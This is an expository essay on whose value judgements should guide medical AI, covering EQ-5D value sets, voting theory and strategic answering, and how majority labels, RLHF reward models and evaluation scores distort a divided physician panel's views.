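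The researchers found participants through professional networks and let them pass the invitation on. More than half had practised for less than five years, and 79 percent were men. The participants judged accuracy and responsiveness, so their rankings provide little evidence of how they weigh autonomy against benefit.

### The claims of clinicians, patients and the public

Even a larger and better-balanced sample of physicians would represent only physicians' judgements. Physicians are worth asking because they know the situations. A psychiatrist, for example, has seen how a night on a locked ward affects people and how patients fare after discharge. Clinicians also answer for their decisions to patients, colleagues and sometimes courts. These are good reasons to ask them which options are defensible, but weaker reasons to let them decide how bad a missed heart attack is, because the patient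 suffers the harm and the clinician may be worried about a lawsuit.

Patients bear the consequences of clinicians' value judgements. If a program estimates the probability of cancer from a mammogram, someone has to choose the probability above which the clinic recalls a woman for a biopsy. A woman who considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy would want to be recalled above 2 percent, and one who considers it 10 times as bad would want to be recalled above 9 percent. A single threshold built into the program must conflict with what at least one of them wants, even if the developer took it from a survey of patients. The clinic could instead show each woman the probability, or ask beforehand how she weighs the two errors and set the threshold to match.

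The argument from patients' stakes therefore counts against using any group's average when a clinician can ask the patient. But some patients are unconscious, and others have no settled preference or don't want to state one. The clinic needs a default for them, and the views of patients who have faced the same choice are a natural source.

The public has a claim to have its judgements represented because it pays for care through taxes or insurance premiums, and any of its members may fall ill. This claim is most persuasive when patients compete for something, such as the last intensive-care bed, because it would be unfair to decide who gets it by either patient's own values. But most people would be judging from a written description of something they have never experienced.

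### EQ-5D value sets

Medicine's existing population references for health states mostly rest on the public's judgements. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each, making 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A value set is a formula that gives each state a utility, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death. Multiplying a state's utility by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so two years in a state with a utility of 0.7 count as 1.4 QALYs.

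The numbers come from time trade-off, in which an interviewer asks how many years of life a respondent would give up to avoid poor health. If a respondent finds ten years in some state as good as seven in full health, the state is worth 0.7 to that person. For the newest British set, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and their co-authors interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 health states (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). The sample matched the UK population by age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. The researchers dropped answers that respondents said they would reconsider, and used a regression to estimate values for the states they hadn't asked about.

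Even with a representative sample, researchers must choose how to average the answers. Suppose five people value a state at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.3, the last value meaning that the person considers it worse than death. The mean is 0.6 and the median 0.8. The mean takes into account how strong that person's aversion is, while the median limits the effect of a single extreme answer. Devlin (2017), in *Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences*, uses social choice theory and welfare economics to examine the criteria for this choice. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, argues that a value set is a major instrument of democratic participation and not just a statistical definition of health. On that view, choosing between the mean and the median is like choosing an electoral system, and a good statistical fit is not enough to justify the choice.

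This matters because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses cost per QALY to judge whether treatments offer England's health service good value. Its previous British value set came from interviews in the 1990s. According to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, by the health economics research organisation OHE, the new set gives relatively more weight to anxiety, depression and usual activities, and relatively less to mobility and self-care. Part of the change may come from the new questionnaire and interview methods rather than from changed values. The new set's numbers are also higher on average and span a narrower range.

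Suppose a treatment costs £4,000 a year and raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8, so that each QALY costs £20,000. If a new value set puts the same two states at 0.75 and 0.875, each QALY would cost £32,000. But a drug that keeps someone alive for an extra year in the worse state would gain 0.75 QALYs instead of 0.6, so its cost per QALY would fall by a fifth.

Real treatments show the same pattern. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that, across 39 past funding decisions, the new values lowered the median cost per QALY by 12 percent for cancer drugs. They raised it by 59 percent for drugs that treat other conditions without affecting how long patients live, such as those for migraine and psoriasis. A drug can therefore become harder to fund even though it works as well as before. Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), written for the pharmaceutical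 industry's British trade association, reports that NICE adopted the new set on 27 August 2026.

### Patients' valuations against the public's

NICE requires valuations of health states from a representative sample of the public, while Sweden's benefits agency prefers valuations from people who are in the health state. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews 82 articles that argue for one approach or the other.

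Supporters of using patients' values say that patients know what the condition is like. Healthy people tend to picture the losses and overlook what stays the same and how people adapt, for example by learning new skills or taking up a different sport. Supporters of using public values reply that adaptation can also distort patients' judgement, because some patients lower their expectations or forget what full health was like. Both sides also appeal to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing whether they will be sick or healthy.

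Patients generally rate their own condition higher than the public rates a description of it, partly because the two groups are doing different tasks. According to *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a meta-analysis found almost identical values overall when both groups judged hypothetical states. Patients gave lower values than the public in studies that used time trade-off.

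Neither the public's values nor the patients' values favour patients in every decision. Suppose the public values a year with a disability at 0.4 QALYs and people who have the disability value it at 0.7. A cure then gains 0.6 QALYs a year using the public's values and 0.3 using the patients'. Extending a disabled person's life by a year gains 0.4 QALYs using the public's values and 0.7 using the patients'. The public's values therefore make the cure look better and the life-extending treatment look worse.

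Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that patients' experience makes them the more accurate source. They also point out that the argument about taxpayers is about a different question. Taxpayers may be entitled to a say in how healthcare money is spent, but that doesn't mean they know what it is like to be ill. Similarly, former psychiatric patients are probably the best source on how distressing an involuntary hold is, but it doesn't follow that they alone should decide when hospitals may use one.

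The answer also depends on what the researcher asks people to imagine. In time trade-off, respondents consider their own health. OHE notes that when researchers ask how the health system should treat people near the end of life, many respondents prioritise quality of life over longer life. Yet the new value set, built from questions about people's own health, tends to favour drugs that extend life. A physician might similarly refuse a feeding tube for themselves, recommend one to a patient, and oppose a hospital policy of using them by force.

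### One reference or several

EQ-5D value sets differ by country because perceptions of health vary across cultures. Harvard Medical School reports that Kohane, who favours tuning models to local differences, said yes when asked at a 2025 conference whether ethical codes for medical AI would have to vary by ZIP code to reflect differences in law, social norms and economic circumstances.

One argument for local references is that a single shared reference can impose a large region's values on a small region. Suppose 55 percent of the 900 physicians in one region choose A, while 90 percent of the 100 physicians in another reject it. The pooled vote is 505 to 495 for A, so the smaller region gets an answer that nine in ten of its physicians oppose.

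Some local differences don't need a separate reference. A rural doctor may refer fewer patients than a city doctor because the nearest emergency department is far away. If both weigh the burden of travel against the danger of delay in the same way, a model that takes distance as an input could use the same values for both.

Local references also need far more raters. Dividing 25 physicians among five regions leaves five in each. If 60 percent of a region's physicians favour holding the psychiatric patient, a random panel of five will still have a majority for discharge about 32 percent of the time. Even a good local reference may not change a model as intended. In 2024, Kohane decided 200 simulated triage comparisons alone and gave three models samples of those decisions as guidance. GPT-4 then agreed with Kohane more often, but Claude agreed less often.

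The moral objection is that a local reference can preserve local injustice. Suppose the doctors in one district routinely send women home with chest pain for which they would refer men. A researcher who collects their decisions will find a higher referral threshold for women, and a developer who tunes a model to the district will reproduce that threshold as a local value. The researcher could detect the difference by using cases that vary only in the patient's sex, but that wouldn't settle what to do about it.

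*Achieving Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in Sub-Saharan Africa (SSA)* proposes that researchers survey each country's population for the values that would guide health priorities, then subject those values to ethical criticism. If the values led to racism, sexism or discrimination, ethicists and the public would revise them together, which the paper calls "laundering". This requires a standard that doesn't come from the survey, and people may disagree about that standard too. But a universal reference needs the same check, since a prejudice that is common everywhere would remain in a worldwide average. A reasonable compromise is to allow local variation only among options within shared legal and ethical limits. That would rule out the district's double standard for women while allowing disagreement over the feeding tube.

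People can also be grouped by their role in health care. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* points out that a model might match the majority of insurers and diverge from the majority of patients, which a single overall score would hide. The finest division gives each person their own reference. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used an online survey to build a personal EQ-5D value set for each of 874 respondents. A personal value set would suit the woman deciding about a biopsy, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide which of two patients should get a bed.

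### Strategic answers

Whichever population researchers choose, its members may not answer honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that nearly every voting rule can give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, accept every possible ranking, and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule except a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

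The chest-pain vote, which the emergency department won under plurality rule, shows how physicians can benefit from misreporting their preferences. If the seven who chose home prefer the clinic to the emergency department, they can pretend that the clinic is their first choice. Together with the eight physicians who already chose the clinic, they give it a 15 to 10 win and avoid the result they like least.

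When physicians choose between two options by majority rule, none of them can gain by voting against their own preference. A physician who wants the patient held can only make discharge more likely by voting for it. The median offers similar protection when physicians report numbers. Suppose 24 physicians report a cost ratio of 5, and a 25th thinks the panel should use 10. That physician can raise the mean to exactly 10 by reporting 130, but the median stays at 5 whatever the physician reports.

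Training a model can remove the protection against dishonest voting that two options give, because a vote may then affect more than which option wins the majority in one case. Suppose a developer trains a model to recommend each option as often as the panel chose it. One of the 18 physicians who would hold the psychiatric patient thinks the model should recommend holding only 60 percent of the time, so that patients still hear the other view. If this physician votes honestly, the model will recommend holding 72 percent of the time. A vote for discharge would lower that to 68 percent, which is closer to what the physician wants.

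The incentive is different if the developer fits one set of value weights to all the votes. A physician who thinks colleagues neglect autonomy could vote to respect a refusal they would override in their own practice, because the vote would raise the weight given to autonomy in the model's advice for every other patient.

Physicians have little reason to misstate their judgements to influence the result of an ordinary survey. The consent screen for Chandak and colleagues' panel described a study of how physicians reason about value judgements, with nothing to win or lose. There is also some evidence that people don't misstate their judgements even when they have an interest in the result. Helgesson and colleagues observe that patients who wanted funding for treatments that improve their health would gain by rating their condition as very bad, yet they often rate it better than the public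 does.

The temptation would be greater if the answers were going to shape a model that advises millions of people. One dishonest rater in a panel of thousands would hardly matter, but an insurer or a campaign group could encourage its members to volunteer and tell them how to answer. Inviting physicians at random would make this harder. Hiding the survey's purpose would too, but then the physicians would be helping to train a model without having agreed to it.

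Knowing the purpose might also change an honest answer. A physician might discharge this psychiatric patient after reading his notes, but might not want a model to recommend discharge for thousands of similar patients whom no psychiatrist has examined. To measure the difference, a researcher could ask a random half of the panel what they would do for the patient and the other half what a model should recommend.

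## What is lost when the combined answer is used to train a model

To train a model on the 25 physicians' votes, a developer must first turn the 18 to 7 split into a training target. Training adjusts the model's probabilities to reduce a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. If the developer records only the majority answer, which for the psychiatric patient is "hold", the penalty is smallest when p is 1. The trained model would then be completely confident in recommending "hold", however narrow the vote.

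With a soft label, the penalty is −0.72 ln p − 0.28 ln(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of "hold". It is smallest when 0.72/p = 0.28/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.72. Entering the 25 votes as 25 separate examples gives the same result. The model has learned the vote distribution, but its users may never see it. If the software always outputs the most likely answer, it will recommend holding all of the next 100 patients like this one, as the model trained on majority labels would. If it instead draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will recommend discharging about 28 of them, selected by chance.

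### How optimisation enlarges a majority

Developers of language models often train on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people say which of two answers they prefer, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with higher rewards. The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer z is

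σ(r(y) − r(z)) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is an answer's reward. For "hold" to win 72 percent of the time, its reward must exceed that of "discharge" by ln(18/7), or 0.94.

The second stage of training also limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out, the developer maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between the new probabilities and the old ones. A larger β means stronger optimisation. If the model starts with a probability q of recommending a hold and ends with p, the quantity to maximise is

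p r(hold) + (1 − p) r(discharge) − (1/β)[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + β(r(hold) − r(discharge)).

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of a hold by (18/7)^β. The table shows the probability that the trained model recommends a hold.

| Panel's vote and starting probability | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
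|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 7, starting at 50% | 72% | 94% | 99% |
| 18 to 7, starting at 28% | 50% | 87% | 98% |
| 13 to 12, starting at 50% | 52% | 56% | 60% |

A model that starts by giving both answers an equal chance reproduces the panel's vote only if β is exactly 1, and one that starts by giving the majority's answer a 28 percent chance does so only if β is 2. Developers use β to control drift, so nothing in the method favours the value that matches the vote. Strong optimisation differs from a majority label in that a narrow majority grows much more slowly than a wide one. But for a vote of 18 to 7, a β of 5 leaves the minority's answer with less than a 1 percent chance, even if the model starts with both answers equally likely. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse. In the theoretical analysis in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025),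 direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same solution.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

With three or more answers, the fitted rewards also determine which answer wins. If the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both answers in each comparison from the same pool, and can give every answer its own reward, the rewards rank the answers by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to an answer drawn at random from the pool. When everyone ranks all the answers, this gives the same order as awarding points for each position in a ranking.

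The proof takes only a few steps. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) doesn't alter the total penalty, so its derivative is zero. That derivative is proportional to the average, over answers z drawn from the pool, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z).

The model's predicted average win rate for y must therefore equal y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted rate against a given pool rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

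Suppose the physicians now consider a patient with chest pain. Thirteen rank the emergency department first, a clinic visit second and staying home last. The other 12 rank the clinic first, home second and the emergency department last.

| | Votes against emergency department | Votes against clinic | Votes against home | Average share | Contests won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
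| Emergency department | | 13 | 13 | 52% | 2 | 0.85 |
| Clinic | 12 | | 25 | 74% | 1 | 1.51 |
| Home | 12 | 0 | | 24% | 0 | 0 |

Most of the panel ranks the emergency department first, so it beats each of the other two options head to head, but the clinic has the highest Borda score and the highest reward. The fitted rewards imply that only 34 percent of physicians prefer the emergency department to the clinic, but the actual figure is 52 percent. If the model starts out equally likely to recommend each option and β is 5, the trained model would recommend the clinic about 96 percent of the time and the emergency department about 3 percent.

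The result reverses if the developer replaces each vote with a majority label before fitting the rewards, as Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do. Each 13 to 12 win then counts as much as the 25 to 0 win, so an answer's average share of votes becomes the share of contests it wins. Ranking answers by contests won is Copeland's rule, and it puts the emergency department first, so the choice of data format changes the advice from a clinic visit to an emergency referral. With such one-sided labels the best rewards can be infinite, but a small penalty on large rewards keeps them finite without changing the order. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the general point that the penalty a developer picks for training acts as an implicit aggregation rule.

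Borda favours answers that few people object to. This is useful when a panel is divided and a sensible compromise exists, and the clinic may be one here. Critics usually say that Borda rewards bland answers. A reward model fitted to physicians' comparisons of written advice could score a vague paragraph that nobody dislikes above a clear recommendation that some physicians reject.

The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. In the chest-pain example, the clinic comes first only if answers recommending home make up more than 4 percent of the pool, assuming the other two options are equally common. With fewer, the clinic's 25 to 0 win over home counts for too little to offset its narrow loss to the emergency department. Yet a language model generating the answers might word "stay at home" one way or 30 ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang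 that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer must still decide how similar two answers have to be to count as neighbours, which is difficult because "go home" and "go home, but come back if the pain returns" differ by only a few words but give different advice.

### Agreement that a reward model overturns

A usable reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it scores answers from the features they share instead of giving each one its own reward. As a result, it can score one answer above another even when every member of a panel prefers the other. The earlier example of 25 physicians who all ranked nonmaleficence above beneficence showed the same failure in a pooled value profile. The theorem by Ge and colleagues behind that example holds even if every rater gives a complete ranking, so collecting more comparisons of the same answers doesn't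 prevent the failure.

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute this to a limit on the reward model's weights. Their example, adapted here to medicine, has one rater and three answers. Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, how fully they explain the risks and how clearly they acknowledge the patient's refusal, and the squares of the two weights must sum to 1. A physician cares twice as much about the refusal as about the risks.

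| | Explains risks | Acknowledges refusal | Physician's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer C | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The physician ranks the answers A, C, B. Two of the three comparisons involve A, whose advantage lies almost entirely in explaining the risks, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that quality. It then scores C below B, although the only rater prefers C, because the gap between them is so small that reversing their order barely worsens the fit.

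In real training, such a limit need not be explicit. When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, any large difference in reward between the answers fits one side's judgements badly, which keeps the weights small.

Ge and colleagues also tried penalising a reward model only when it contradicts a majority. The model then follows the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and a weighted sum of the features can produce it. But they proved that any rule that scores answers by such a sum, and uses only the results of majority votes between pairs of answers, can still overturn a unanimous preference. They then designed a rule that follows the majority's ranking under the same conditions and never places an answer below one that everyone considers worse. Among the answers that some set of weights could rank first, the rule picks the one that wins the most pairwise votes,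 then fills each later place in the same way. They present the rule as theory and don't claim that it outperforms existing training methods.

The result matters more in practice when the raters are principles than when they are people, since twenty-five physicians may seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle in a written set, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. If a developer did this with the four principles of medical ethics, a reward model could score an answer lower even though it was better for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice.

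### What a single round of votes cannot reveal

Even a perfect record of the 18 to 7 split could come from very different panels. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies anonymous comparisons in which each person must pick one of two options. It proves that such data reveal the overall balance of preference, but cannot separate lasting disagreement from passing variation or from raters who would have preferred to answer "neither". Each panel in the table would produce, on average, 18 votes to hold and seven to discharge.

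| Panel | Physicians who change their answer when asked again | Physicians who choose "neither" if offered |
|---|---|---|
| Each physician chooses to hold 72% of the time | 40% | 0% |
| Eighteen always hold and seven always discharge | 0% | 0% |
| Eleven always hold and 14 have no preference, so they pick at random | 28% | 56% |

A soft label of 72 to 28 is identical for all three panels, but a developer should respond differently to each. The variation on the first panel is noise, and averaging removes it. The second panel has two settled positions, and no physician on the third favours discharge.

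Asking the same physicians twice measures the lasting disagreement, and offering "neither" as an answer measures the missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues proved that doing both identifies all three quantities if a physician's two answers are independent given the physician's settled view. A physician who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency would violate that condition and make the disagreement look more lasting than it is.

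Comparisons also hide how strongly people care. Suppose each physician chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards that measure how good that physician thinks each option is. On one panel, all 25 physicians prefer holding the patient by 0.94 units, so each chooses it 72 percent of the time. On another, 20 physicians prefer holding by 2.2 units and choose it 90 percent of the time, while five prefer discharge by 12 units and choose it practically every time. Both panels split 18 to 7 on average, but the average preference is 0.94 units in favour of holding on the first panel and 0.64 units in favour of discharge on the second. The votes hide this difference because once a physician is nearly certain to choose discharge, a stronger preference barely changes how often they choose it. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever the chance of choosing an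 option isn't a linear function of how much better it seems.

The same gap in the data affects goals other than the highest average. Suppose one answer is worth 2 units to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who wants advice that works tolerably for everyone would choose the first. With only one comparison from each rater, a developer can't tell an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views.

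Slightly richer questions recover much of this information. Halpern and colleagues report that, in models where preferences are weighted sums of known features, two comparisons from each rater are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how the different types of rater are distributed. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can do something similar, and their response times also carry information about how strong their preferences are. A panel that judges 50 cases under identifiable codes already supplies far more than two linked comparisons per physician, so the loss occurs when a developer removes the codes and pools the votes.

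These methods still infer strength of preference from patterns of choice. The Bradley–Terry formula treats a physician who always chooses discharge as caring more than one who sometimes wavers, but the first physician may just be more decisive. So even if the statistical problem is solved, Arrow's doubt about comparing strength of preference between people remains.

### How much welfare a trained model can lose

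Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from this missing information with a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest average utility any model could give the raters by the average utility the trained model gives them, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 5 means the trained model may give raters only a fifth of the highest possible average utility. A rater with utility function u prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where utilities run from 0 to 1 and η describes how sharply choices respond to differences in utility.

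They proved that if each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η),

even with unlimited raters. RLHF without a limit on drift can do worse than this, but never worse than the square of it.

| η | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
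|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Losses grow as choices become more reliable because people waver more between options they value almost equally, so wavering carries information about the strength of their preferences. Suppose η is 10, and 95 percent of physicians give "hold" a utility of 0.011 and "discharge" 0, while the other 5 percent give "discharge" 1 and "hold" 0. "Hold" wins 50.1 percent of the votes, so a model optimised without a limit would always recommend it. The average utility of discharge is 0.05 and that of holding is about 0.01, so the model provides roughly a fifth of the benefit it could. These are the physicians' utilities, and the patient's own welfare enters the calculation only if patients are among the raters.

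A limit on drift can make matters much worse, because it may rule out the answer that most comparisons involved. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with answers A, B and C, in which nearly every comparison involves C but the model starts out almost never giving it and can't move far enough to do so. In an example with η = 10, most raters value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward. The model then chooses B, whose average utility is one five-hundredth of A's. In this setting, the worst case for RLHF gets exponentially worse as η increases.

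With these numbers, however, C has to appear in the pool more than 20,000 times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the pool matches the answers the model starts out giving. They prove that ordinary preference training has no good general guarantee, but they don't estimate how much welfare any actual medical model loses. Halpern and colleagues also cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao with the more favourable subtitle *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. A different training method, based on maximal lotteries, has the lowest distortion in the table with or without a drift limit.

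### The Glasgow intensive-care study

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with real clinicians to test what happens when a clinical model is trained on majority labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow each graded the same 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The records contained only six measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline.

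The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, using random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The models' grades agreed poorly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.255 between pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for the patients who were discharged and 0.267 for those who died.

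Sylolypavan and colleagues tested consensus by training one model on the majority grade from all 11 consultants and another on the majority grade from a selected few. They selected consultants whose grades a model could learn to reproduce with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. On the Bern records, the first model scored 0.254 and the second scored 0.438. The second model did better than nearly all the models trained on individual consultants' grades.

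This is fair evidence that pooling everyone's labels can harm prediction, but the size of the difference depends on the test. A prediction counted as correct only if it was an A for a patient about to be discharged or an E for one about to die, so a B for a patient who left for the ward within the hour was a mistake. Consultants seldom used E, and one gave it to only one record out of 60. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and let intermediate grades count towards discharge or death, the selected majority did only slightly better. They also caution that the training set was small and unbalanced.

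Discharge and death are facts, so testing against them can't show which consultants had the right values. A careful physician might keep a stable patient for another night because the ward is short of nurses, and this would count as an error in the test. Selecting for learnable grades is also risky for value judgements, because a physician who follows one simple rule is easy to imitate, while one whose respect for a refusal depends on the patient's understanding and circumstances may look inconsistent to a model given only six numbers. Even among the consultants with learnable grades, the models for two of them agreed with a kappa of just 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be valid and clinically useful, and that a majority vote could lose them.

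### The case for a single target

Despite these losses, a hospital may have good reasons to train a model towards one answer per case, most obviously consistency. Two patients with the same history, risk and refusal have a strong claim to the same treatment, but a model that sampled from the 72 to 28 distribution could detain one and discharge the other at random. The seven physicians might also object, since they voted for discharge because the patient refused, not by chance.

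A single target also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If a hospital adopts a policy of holding such patients, its ethics committee can review the policy, a family can challenge it and the hospital can change it. Nobody can defend a single lottery outcome in the same way. But this supports a written policy more than a majority label, because a record of 18 votes to hold contains no reasons that the hospital could give the family.

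Combining votes can also protect patients from the prejudice of a few physicians. Suppose 25 physicians judge the same chest pain in a man and a woman, and three of them would refer only the man. If 20 vote to refer the man and 17 vote to refer the woman, a majority label refers both, while a soft label teaches the model to refer 80 percent of such men and 68 percent of such women. In a closer case, the same three physicians could make the difference between 14 votes to refer the man and 11 to refer the woman. The soft label would then preserve a gap of 12 percentage points, but the majority label would teach the model to refer every such man and no such woman. Majority labels can therefore hide or magnify a minority's prejudice, depending on how close the vote is, so a developer who relies on them for protection needs to test pairs of cases like these.

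The loss from training on a single target depends on whether everyone who uses the model needs the same thing from it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that RLHF improves expected performance when the objective is stable and matches the reward used in training. A model that checks whether a referral letter contains the required facts has such an objective. When the right weighting of values changes from one use to the next, training on a single weighting concentrates the model on answers that suit that weighting and leaves fewer good options for a patient who weighs the risks differently.

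A developer who wants a single model can also limit how much it favours the majority. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to find the model with the highest total welfare among those that keep the harm to every person or group below a chosen limit. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, which makes the optimisation manageable, and they illustrate the method with real preferences about kidney allocation and other choices. For two blocs of 18 and seven physicians, such a limit could make the model respect some of the refusals that the majority would override, though the hospital would have to decide how many.

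## What is lost when the combined answer is used to evaluate a model

Suppose an AI model always recommends holding the psychiatric patient whom 18 of 25 physicians would hold. The model scores 100 percent against the majority label. A physician drawn at random from the panel scores 72 percent on average, because seven of the 25 chose discharge.

Experts therefore look weak on any test full of cases that divide them. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who sides with the majority 60 percent of the time. Over 100 such cases, the expert has less than a 2 in 100,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. A model that always predicted the more common answer would score 100.

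An evaluator could instead compare the model with one physician drawn at random. If the model recommends holding with probability p, its expected score is

0.72p + 0.28(1 − p) = 0.28 + 0.44p.

A model's expected agreement with a physician rises with p, the probability that it recommends holding, so a model that always recommends holding scores highest, at 72 percent. A model that reproduces the vote distribution (p = 0.72) scores about 60 percent because it sometimes recommends discharge, as the minority did. Two different physicians from the panel agree only 58 percent of the time, so the model that always recommends holding agrees with physicians more often than they agree with one another.

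Neither score shows whose values are better. If another panel voted 18 to 7 for discharge, the model that always recommends holding would fall from 100 to 0 percent against the majority label, and from 72 to 28 percent against a random physician, even though its advice had not changed. The popular answer for a biopsy is at least evidence of the correct one, but for the dilemma the scores measure only popularity. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) draws a similar distinction for recordings of emotional speech, between agreement statistics, which describe the listeners, and accuracy against their most common answer, which tests a model on a compressed version of what they heard. If two answers tie, a model can be marked wrong for giving one that as many listeners chose as the "correct" one.

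### Scores that use the whole distribution

Other scores compare the model's probabilities with all 25 votes. One is the log score, the penalty developers use to train a model on soft labels. In this case it is −0.72 ln p − 0.28 ln(1 − p).

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's probability of a hold and the vote, counting a hold as 1 and discharge as 0:

0.72(1 − p)² + 0.28p².

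The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the panel's distribution and the model's depends on which comes first. With the panel first, it equals the log score minus 0.59, the lowest log score possible on this case. All of these measures are lowest, and therefore best, when the model gives a hold a probability of exactly 72 percent.

| Model's probability of a hold | Match with majority label | Match with random physician | Log score | Brier score | Divergence, panel first | Divergence, model first |
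|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 72% | 1.30 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 72% | 72% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 30% | 41% | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Among the models that miss the target, the log score ranks the 30 percent model above the 99 percent model, and the Brier score does the reverse. The log score heavily penalises the 99 percent model for almost ruling out an answer that 28 percent of the panel gave. An evaluator who worries mainly about a model that almost rules out defensible options therefore has a reason to prefer the log score. The Brier score is more suitable if the bigger worry is a model that favours the opposite answer to most physicians.

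Language models are awkward to score this way because, as Chandak and colleagues found, they rarely vary their answers. If an evaluator treats ten identical answers as a probability of 1, a single dissenting physician makes the log score infinite. Asking a model to predict the vote instead may not work well. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in Arabic, found that language models did not consistently match the human raters better when asked for a vote count than when asked for a plain yes or no.

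Even a perfect score on these measures means only that the model predicts the panel's votes, including any prejudice in them.

### How the choice of labels and scores changes the winner

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that two scores can rank a pair of systems in opposite orders unless one always rises when the other does. The disagreement between the log and Brier scores is an example of this.

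They then tested how much this matters by having five language models judge whether online comments were toxic. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked best on accuracy against the majority label and on the divergence in one direction. Mistral Small ranked best on the divergence in the other direction and on a squared-error score. The researchers checked each choice by measuring how often the model and the human raters would make the same decision to allow or remove a comment. Claude matched the raters 61 percent of the time and Mistral Small only 6 percent.

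But the result depended on what the raters meant. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, and some people who gave it might also have accepted "toxic". When Guerdan and colleagues assumed that 30 percent of them would have, Mistral Small matched the raters 84 percent of the time and Claude 55 percent. Choosing a model by its accuracy against the majority label still led to Claude, which was now about a third worse than the best choice.

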